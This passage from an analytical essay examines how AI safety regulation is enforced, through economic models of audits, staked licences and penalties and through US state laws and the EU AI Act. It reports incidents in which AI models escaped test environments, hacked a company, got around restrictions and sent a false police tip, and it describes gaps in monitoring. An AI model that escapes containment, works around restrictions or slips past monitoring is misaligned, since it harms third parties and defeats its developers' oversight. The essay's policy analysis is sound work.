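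The outcome is worse if the developer overestimates enforcement. At the same sanction, if the developer does no safety work because it expects the specialist to comply, the specialist would stop at 0.25, half the unregulated level. Uncertainty about the product could help, though, because a specialist that can't control its safety exactly may aim above the minimum, just as water polluters aim to discharge less than their limits allow. A margin of 0.01 would cancel the loss in this example.

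### A provider that bets on its own model

A regulator normally has to show that a company broke a rule. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose requiring AI model providers to stake their own money on passing a statistical test. A provider loses its stake if the evidence of its compliance is weak, so the burden of proof moves from the regulator to the provider.

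Suppose a model must answer more than 90 per cent of test questions safely. The provider pays an entry fee of 15 and chooses how boldly to bet. With a moderate bet, the regulator multiplies the stake by 1.05 after each safe answer and by 0.55 after each unsafe one. On average, the stake stays the same for a model that is safe exactly 90 per cent of the time and shrinks for a worse one. The final amount determines how much of the market the provider may serve, up to a share worth 250.

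The general formula for the value of the licence after n questions is

min{C × [1 + λ₁(h₁ − τ)] × … × [1 + λₙ(hₙ − τ)], R},

where C is the fee, R the cap and τ the required safe rate. Each h is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and each λ is the size of the provider's bet, 0.5 in the example. A provider that knows its model breaks the rule can't expect to recover the fee with any bet, so it stays out. A compliant provider can find a bet that pays on average, so it enters.

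The further a provider exceeds the requirement, the less evidence it needs. With the best bets, a model that is safe 95 per cent of the time typically reaches the cap after about 170 questions, while one that is safe 91 per cent of the time takes about 4,900. A short test could therefore leave a barely compliant provider with only a small share of the market.

The scheme can still make both kinds of error. A non-compliant provider that enters anyway can win the full licence by luck, but the chance of this is at most the fee divided by the cap, or 6 per cent here. For the regulator this is a missed violation, though statisticians would call it a false positive because the test starts from the assumption that the provider is in violation. A compliant provider can also lose its fee through bad luck, and the scheme sets no fixed limit on how often this happens. Singh and colleagues require only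 that compliant providers gain on average, which doesn't protect a small company that can't afford to lose the fee once.

Collecting the fee in advance avoids one problem with fines, which is that a provider may later have too few assets to pay them. But the provider loses no more than the fee, even if its model causes far more harm.

The scheme also requires the regulator to commit to keeping forfeited fees. If it works perfectly, only compliant providers enter, so every provider that loses its fee is innocent. A regulator who realised this would want to refund the fees, and non-compliant providers would then start to enter. Siegel and Strulovici's ideal trial, which only innocent defendants attend, has the same weakness.

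Some rules can't be enforced through such bets. If a screening tool must approve between 40 and 60 per cent of applicants, a provider could switch at random between a tool that approves everyone and one that approves nobody, and the results would look compliant. Singh and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable through these bets only if no mixture of prohibited models looks like a permitted one and a technical condition about borderline cases holds. A minimum accuracy requirement meets this test, because mixing two inaccurate models can't produce an accurate one.

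In one experiment, the regulator wanted to keep out image classifiers that told land birds from water birds by looking at the background. Once the test had been calibrated on 300 images, the licence of a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while an ordinary model never recovered its fee. The regulator's task was easy because it defined the violation using a model trained the same way as the violator. A real regulator may not know in advance what a violation looks like. The statistics are also valid only if the test is representative of real use, so a model that behaves better in tests than in use could still win a licence.

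### Rare audits and huge penalties

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study a lender that uses an algorithm to score loan applicants, some of whom may fake their information. The lender is like a safety regulator, and the applicants are like developers who could falsify the documents the regulator relies on.

The lender announces how often it will detect each kind of fake and how severe the penalty will be. Applicants then decide whether to qualify honestly, fake something or give up. Let D be what an applicant saves by faking, p the chance of detection, and Δ the difference between being accepted and being caught. Faking doesn't pay when

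pΔ ≥ D.

In the paper's example, earning a credential costs an applicant 0.6 and faking an asset statement costs 0.2, so the difference in cost, D, is 0.4. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so the difference in payoff, Δ, is 2. At a detection rate of 5 per cent, the risk of getting caught adds 0.1 to the cost of faking, for a total of 0.3, and the applicant fakes the statement. At 20 per cent or more, the applicant earns the credential.

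This threshold leaves out false accusations, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add in a later version where unqualified applicants can only fake or not apply. Someone who doesn't apply can't be falsely accused, so false accusations don't weaken deterrence there as they do in Png's theory. They would weaken it if unqualified applicants could choose to qualify honestly. In the example, if audits flagged honest applicants a tenth as often as fakers, the detection rate needed to deter faking would rise from 20 to 22 per cent.

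False accusations still harm honest applicants. Once audits catch faking often enough to deter it, further audits only flag more honest applicants, who stop applying if audits become too frequent. The best policy is to audit just enough to deter faking.

The lender can do this with frequent audits and a moderate penalty, or with rare audits and a huge one. The table compares two policies for the same example, in which audits flag honest applicants a tenth as often as fakers and the harm to a wrongly accused applicant is Δ²/2.

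| | Moderate penalty | Huge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between accepted and caught, Δ | 2 | 20 |
| Detection rate, p | 20% | 2% |
| Honest applicants wrongly flagged | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harm to each one flagged | 2 | 200 |
| Average harm per honest applicant | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Both policies deter faking, because pΔ is 0.4 in each. The lender prefers the huge penalty because it can then inspect less and turn away fewer good customers by mistake. The wrongly accused bear the penalty, so a lender that ignores their suffering will set it as high as the law allows. The moderate penalty is better for society, because multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies the harm to each accused person by a hundred, while the number accused falls only to a tenth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that if faking becomes more tempting, society should audit more and leave the penalty unchanged.

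This result depends on how quickly the harm grows with the penalty. If the harm were proportional to the penalty, average harm would be the same under both policies, and society too would prefer the one with fewer audits. That may be roughly true of ordinary fines for a large AI company, but probably not of a ban or a fine that threatens the company's survival. Rare audits may also deter less than the formula implies, since participants in Baumann and Friehe's experiment responded to the chance of punishment but not to its size.

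Enforcement is harder when a violator has several ways to cheat. If a developer can falsify either its test results or its incident log, checking only one may move the fraud to the other. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that with many such routes and a fixed limit on inspections, finding the best audit plan is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every large instance quickly. If the enforcer can instead buy any number of inspections at a fixed price each, it is easy to compute how to deter the most valuable cases.

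### Which errors the models allow

The table shows whether an enforcer can commit in each model, and which mistakes can happen.

| Model | Commitment | False findings | Accidental violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bova and colleagues | Yes, through visible investment | No | No |
| Laufer and colleagues | Yes, through a fixed minimum | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes, through fixed licence terms | Yes | Not directly |
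| Ebrahimi and Franceschetti | Yes, through an announced audit policy | Yes, when they assess welfare | No |
| *Governing AI Forgetting* | No | Set aside in the main analysis | Set aside in the main analysis |

The last row refers to *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which studies whether AI companies remove people's data from their models on request. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete, the auditor chooses how hard to inspect, and neither can commit to a choice in advance. A single parameter covers both failed deletions and false alarms, but the main analysis fixes it at one, so the results don't account for changes in either error. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies and leaves noisy verification for future work.

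None of the models in the table combines commitment, false findings and accidental violations. Singh and colleagues come closest, because they allow for providers that are unsure how good their own models are. An overconfident provider might enter without realising that its model breaks the rule, which would be an accidental violation. The test wouldn't deter that provider from entering, but it would still limit the provider's chance of a full licence to 6 per cent.

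The model by Bova and colleagues includes rare random changes of strategy, but these represent companies trying something new. Adding unintended lapses would change its main result, because a good regulator would sometimes catch violations even by companies that meant to be safe. If these companies lapsed 10 per cent of the time and each regulator oversaw one company, a good regulator would catch a violation 6 per cent of the time, so a bounty above 16.7 would cover its costs. Vigilant pay would need to be only about 1.04, but the government would pay it far more often than the bounty, so the average cost would be about the same.

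Bounties could therefore work in an industry with frequent lapses. But a regulator that spent nothing on tools could also earn 16.7 by reporting a violation that never happened, so the government would need a reliable way to check each report before paying.

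## AI safety laws and the errors their enforcers can make

Three American states and the European Union now threaten AI developers with fines over safety. The state fines are so small compared with the developers' revenue that they would deter little even if courts never made a mistake.

The state laws closely resemble each other. California passed the first, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which lawmakers rewrote in *S. 8828*, and Illinois with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The laws cover companies that train a *frontier model*, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and reserve the main fines for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

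These large developers must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about these risks.

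The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces its rules for these providers itself, and *Article 101* of the Act sets out the fines.

| Law | Who investigates | Who decides | What they must prove | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | State court | A missing or inadequate document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
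| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | State court | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney General and the state emergency agency | State court | The same, or failure to commission an audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Commission, with review by the Court of Justice | An infringement, or a failure to provide information or access, through intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

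California's law doesn't specify how strong the proof must be before a court imposes a fine, so the ordinary civil standard presumably applies. It does set standards of proof for whistleblower claims. An employee who works on safety risks must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her disclosure contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way even without the disclosure. This puts most of the risk of error on the company, which makes sense if employees stay silent for fear of retaliation.

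In the EU, one body both investigates and judges providers, but with some safeguards. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

### Enforcement so far

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes his demand for more information about this and other incidents. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his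 office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists two claims, public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both rest on laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 may not fit the attack well, because most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a hack that injured nobody may not qualify. A prosecutor could still argue under SB 53 that a developer broke its own framework or misled the public about it.

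No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that his complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight other states were already suing the company, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

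The European Commission is looking at the same attack and at three incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the replies arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

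It isn't clear whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that stem from development.

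New York and Illinois have no record to examine, because their laws take effect in January 2027.

### What a fine adds to the cost of violating

Suppose half of all cases reach adjudication, whether or not the firm complied, and the error rates are α = 0.05 and β = 0.30, as in the running example. By the deterrence condition, a fine then raises the expected cost of violating by 0.5 × 0.65, or 32.5 per cent of the fine. A $1 million fine adds $325,000. These inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the error rates of AI enforcers.

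*Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, which is about $185 million a day, or $1 million every eight minutes. The growth rates in the same report imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so $50 billion is a reasonable round figure for a large developer's annual revenue.

| Fine | Size | Added to the expected cost of violating |
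|---|---|---|
| State maximum, first violation | $1 million | $325,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $975,000 |
| First-violation maximum in earlier California and New York bills | $10 million | $3.25 million |
| 3% of $50 billion turnover | $1.5 billion | $488 million |

The $10 million maximum appears in the California Legislature's analysis of the changes to SB 53 and in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The cut could have weakened deterrence. Suppose a developer skips a risk assessment that its framework requires, releases a model one day early and gains an extra 1 per cent of a day's revenue, about $1.85 million. Deterring this would take a fine of at least about $5.7 million, so a $10 million fine would be enough, but fines of $1 million or $3 million would not.

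A prosecutor could reach that sum by charging six violations, because the maximum applies to each one. But SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and a court might treat six skipped steps in one assessment as a single breach. Fines also have to reflect the severity of the violation, so many would fall below the maximum.

A small fine also weakens the threat to sue, because a contested case against a rich developer may well cost a state more than $1 million. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed would put the fines into one of the Attorney General's funds. This would give that office some reason to sue, though the fines probably wouldn't cover a long trial. Public pressure may be a stronger motive for an elected official.

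Bonta's suit seeks to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones, which could be a larger penalty than a fine. But giving up profits can't deter violations by itself unless punishment is certain. If half of violations are adjudicated and 30 per cent of those are missed, a violator would lose its gain only 35 per cent of the time.

The European fine is large enough to affect a big developer's plans, but the maximum depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, and AI companies grow very quickly. *Fortune* put Anthropic's revenue at $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Four such quarters would total $5.6 billion, 3 per cent of which is $168 million. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, the maximum could be about nine times higher for a decision made in 2027 than for one made in 2026.

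Europe's threat also has a credibility problem. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could worsen tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If the Commission expects a billion-dollar fine to start a trade dispute, it may settle for a much smaller one.

The maximum fine is €15 million for any provider with annual turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of €50 million, that is 30 per cent of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a mistaken fine near the maximum could close a small company that had complied with the law.

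### Lost customers and lost markets

A finding of violation also harms a developer's reputation. If customers responded by taking 1 per cent of their business elsewhere, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would lose $500 million. California's sanction would then total $501 million and add about $163 million to the expected cost of violating, nearly all of it from lost business.

That estimate may be too high. Customers can punish a developer only by switching to another, and they have little reason to switch if they accept OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the same problem. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity whatever the verdict. If half the lost business comes from being sued, and compliant firms are as likely to be sued as violators, that half does not deter violations, and the deterrent effect of lost business falls to about $81 million.

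Access to the European market may matter more than fines or reputation. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe brought in a fifth of that $50 billion in annual revenue, each month without European sales would cost $833 million, so two months would cost more than the maximum fine. A developer that could sell an older model in the meantime would lose less.

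The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent and the evidence supports a finding of infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding). This lenient standard is easier to justify when a model might cause serious damage within days than when a developer has submitted a document late. A compliant developer would lose sales while its model was off the market, even if the Commission later closed the case.

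### Rules that developers write for themselves

A developer can violate any of the three state laws by failing to follow its own framework. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to incidents. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Neither law sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

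A court can fairly easily judge whether a firm kept a specific promise, such as having an outside laboratory run a test before every release. It will struggle to judge a promise to take appropriate precautions, because experts can reasonably disagree about what is appropriate. If vague wording raised both error rates to 0.40, a $1 million fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of violating.

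Developers have some reason to prefer vague promises. If a developer makes a specific promise and accidentally breaks it 10 per cent of the time, its expected fines at the usual error rates are a trivial $32,500 or so. If a state could fine it $1.5 billion for the same breach, its expected fines would be about $49 million, and its lawyers would probably advise it to promise less. Larger fines therefore work badly unless someone other than the developer sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

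According to Legilist's *S 10456* (2026), a New York bill would require the new state office to set minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill was still in committee in May 2026. It would stop developers from choosing an easy standard, but somebody would have to decide what level of risk is unreasonable.

Governor Hochul had already objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments aligned the law with California's and mostly replaced a vague duty set by the state with duties that developers define for themselves.

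### Evidence from the developer's own files

The states rely heavily on developers to report their own incidents. California requires a report within 15 days of the developer discovering an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents never faces a deadline. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to avoid the deadline by not drawing the obvious conclusion, but it still helps only if somebody looks at the evidence.

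A developer that looks for violations can still miss them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested the system OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its internal AI agents and reported in October that the system had gaps. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. If a company's records are incomplete and omit a violation, the company may honestly report that it found none, and a court that relies on those records will miss the violation too.

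Low fines also make concealment cheap. Suppose a developer must report an incident but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the authorities will find out if it doesn't. For a first violation, the expected fine for concealing the incident is at most $200,000, while reporting it could lead to a lawsuit and lost customers. Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, which is a good reason to protect them. The EU can fine a provider as much for withholding information as for the violation itself, so the provider gains less by obstructing an investigation.

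METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, also from October 2026, shows how much an outsider's judgment can depend on access. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

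Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An adjudicator who read only the published report would probably have been too optimistic. All three state laws let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt matters more than whether the July conclusion was correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer reports "low risk" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent when it is high. A regulator who initially puts the chance of high risk at 10 per cent should lower it only to 8.6 per cent after reading a "low risk" report.

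The Commission can collect better evidence. It may demand as much access to a model as the provider's employees have, including the *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that nobody at the company can follow the evaluation. It will need people who can use this access, and it can appoint independent experts or members of its scientific panel.

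### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, they must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the version the state Senate passed, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer publishes a summary of the findings.

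These rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose the auditor and could hire a more lenient one the next year. Suppose AI audits determined whether developers were fined, and missed violations as often as the Gujarat audits did. A $1 million fine would then add $150,000 to the expected cost of violating under the old Gujarat system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, and $405,000 under the reformed one. Chimney emissions are easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so the difference between the two systems could be smaller or larger for AI audits.

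The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, also relies on auditors that the companies hire. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before those standards are set. The commitments are voluntary, so an adverse audit might do no more than embarrass a company.

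Congress is considering a stronger arrangement, a draft bill under which the government would license and oversee auditors, though developers would still hire them (DLA Piper, 2026). The threat of losing their licence didn't keep auditors honest in Gujarat, so the government would probably also have to repeat some of the auditors' tests without warning.

The EU comes closest to the reformed system, because the Commission appoints the experts who evaluate models on its behalf. It must consider any contracts they have had with providers in at least the previous 12 months. Requiring strict independence may leave it with few candidates, since the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 delayed audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The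 final law doesn't require audits.

California keeps incident reports confidential and will release only anonymised totals, so a developer there may find it hard to tell a careful enforcer from an inactive one.

### Accidents and choices

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that during tests and internal use, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

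These were real lapses by a company that presumably meant to keep its models under control. Other developers have had such lapses too. According to Punto Informatico, the EU's technology commissioner has cited loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at organisations that evaluate models.

As in the tank example, evidence of a lapse is more credible when lapses are common. If models escape in 20 per cent of the cases that investigators check, and logs are as accurate as the tank tests, 78 per cent of the logs that indicate an escape are correct. A court that has read several developers' admissions will probably not dismiss the next log as a glitch.

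The court still has to decide whether an escape broke the law. An unintended action violates SB 53 only if it involves something such as the developer breaking its own safety framework or failing to report a critical incident, and a false police tip is unlikely to count as a critical incident. The EU can fine a firm only for intentional or negligent violations. KultureGeek reports that in Anthropic's three earlier incidents, a testing partner called Irregular had misconfigured the environment, giving Claude real internet access when it should have had none. That sounds like an accident, though a court might ask why nobody checked the connection.

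The California suit depends on the same question. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, and says it was one of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI describes a challenge facing the whole industry. Both could be right. A developer can't predict what a model will do in a given test, just as a factory can't control each day's discharge, but both can decide how large a safety margin to leave. Running the next test with the same margin after several escapes looks more like a choice.

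Frequent accidents can also hide deliberate neglect, such as a cut in spending on containment, because both produce similar logs. But if courts punish every accident in full, developers will have less reason to look for incidents and report them. California's law takes a middle course by excusing misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for breaking a framework, though the fine depends on how severe the violation is.

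Investigators need the power to obtain budgets and emails, and the expertise to understand them, to tell neglect from accident. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A few specialists could help a lot, but they would be investigating companies that have thousands of specialists.

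### Making developers pay for harm

Some of these difficulties disappear if developers pay for the harm they cause. *Tort law*, which lets injured people sue for damages, already makes this possible. According to Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits under their AI safety acts, and California leaves fines to its Attorney General but lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. All three acts leave duties under other laws in place, so a company hacked by an AI agent can still sue under tort law.

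Damages have no $1 million limit and grow with the harm. Victims can sue even when an attorney general is busy or unwilling. Under strict liability, they also do not have to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate, which is the question an adjudicator is most likely to get wrong.

Tort law does little about near misses. Suppose one escape in a thousand causes $10 billion of damage and the rest cause almost none. The average harm is about $10 million per escape, but a developer with only $2 billion to lose expects to pay about $2 million per escape. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover such losses.

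Several companies may also contribute to the same accident, as the misconfigured test shows. New York's law expressly allows a developer to argue that somebody else was responsible. How a court divides liability among the companies can determine whether any of them takes care to prevent accidents.

Suppose a developer and its testing partner face a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would cost 100. Each can spend 3 on a precaution that lowers the chance by five percentage points, which saves 5 on average. If they split the damages equally, each saves only 2.5 by taking its precaution, so neither takes it. If the developer pays all the damages, it takes its own precaution, but the partner has no reason to act unless their contract requires it. If only careless parties pay, both take precautions, because a company that skipped its own while its partner was careful would save 3 but expect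 to pay 15 in damages.

The last rule works only if the court can tell who was careful. If its choice between the two companies is no better than random, they are back to equal shares on average, and neither takes the precaution. The argument against relying on courts is that they lack the expertise to tell. Specialists at METR, with access to unpublished evidence, could not confidently rule out misalignment at Anthropic, and a judge or jury would start with much less knowledge.

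Courts decide technical cases about aircraft and surgery with the help of expert witnesses, but they make many mistakes. If courts ruled on half of cases and erred as often as in the malpractice trials, a $1 million fine would add only $170,000 to the expected cost of violating. Medicine also has textbooks and long-established standards of care, while AI developers are still working out how to contain their models.

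A specialist agency would have more expertise but would also make errors, and it might depend on the companies for staff and information. Courts probably judge most reliably after an accident, when they can see the damage and often trace it to a particular model. They are much less able to decide whether a test that harmed nobody was too dangerous to run, which a regulator needs to know to prevent the first catastrophe.
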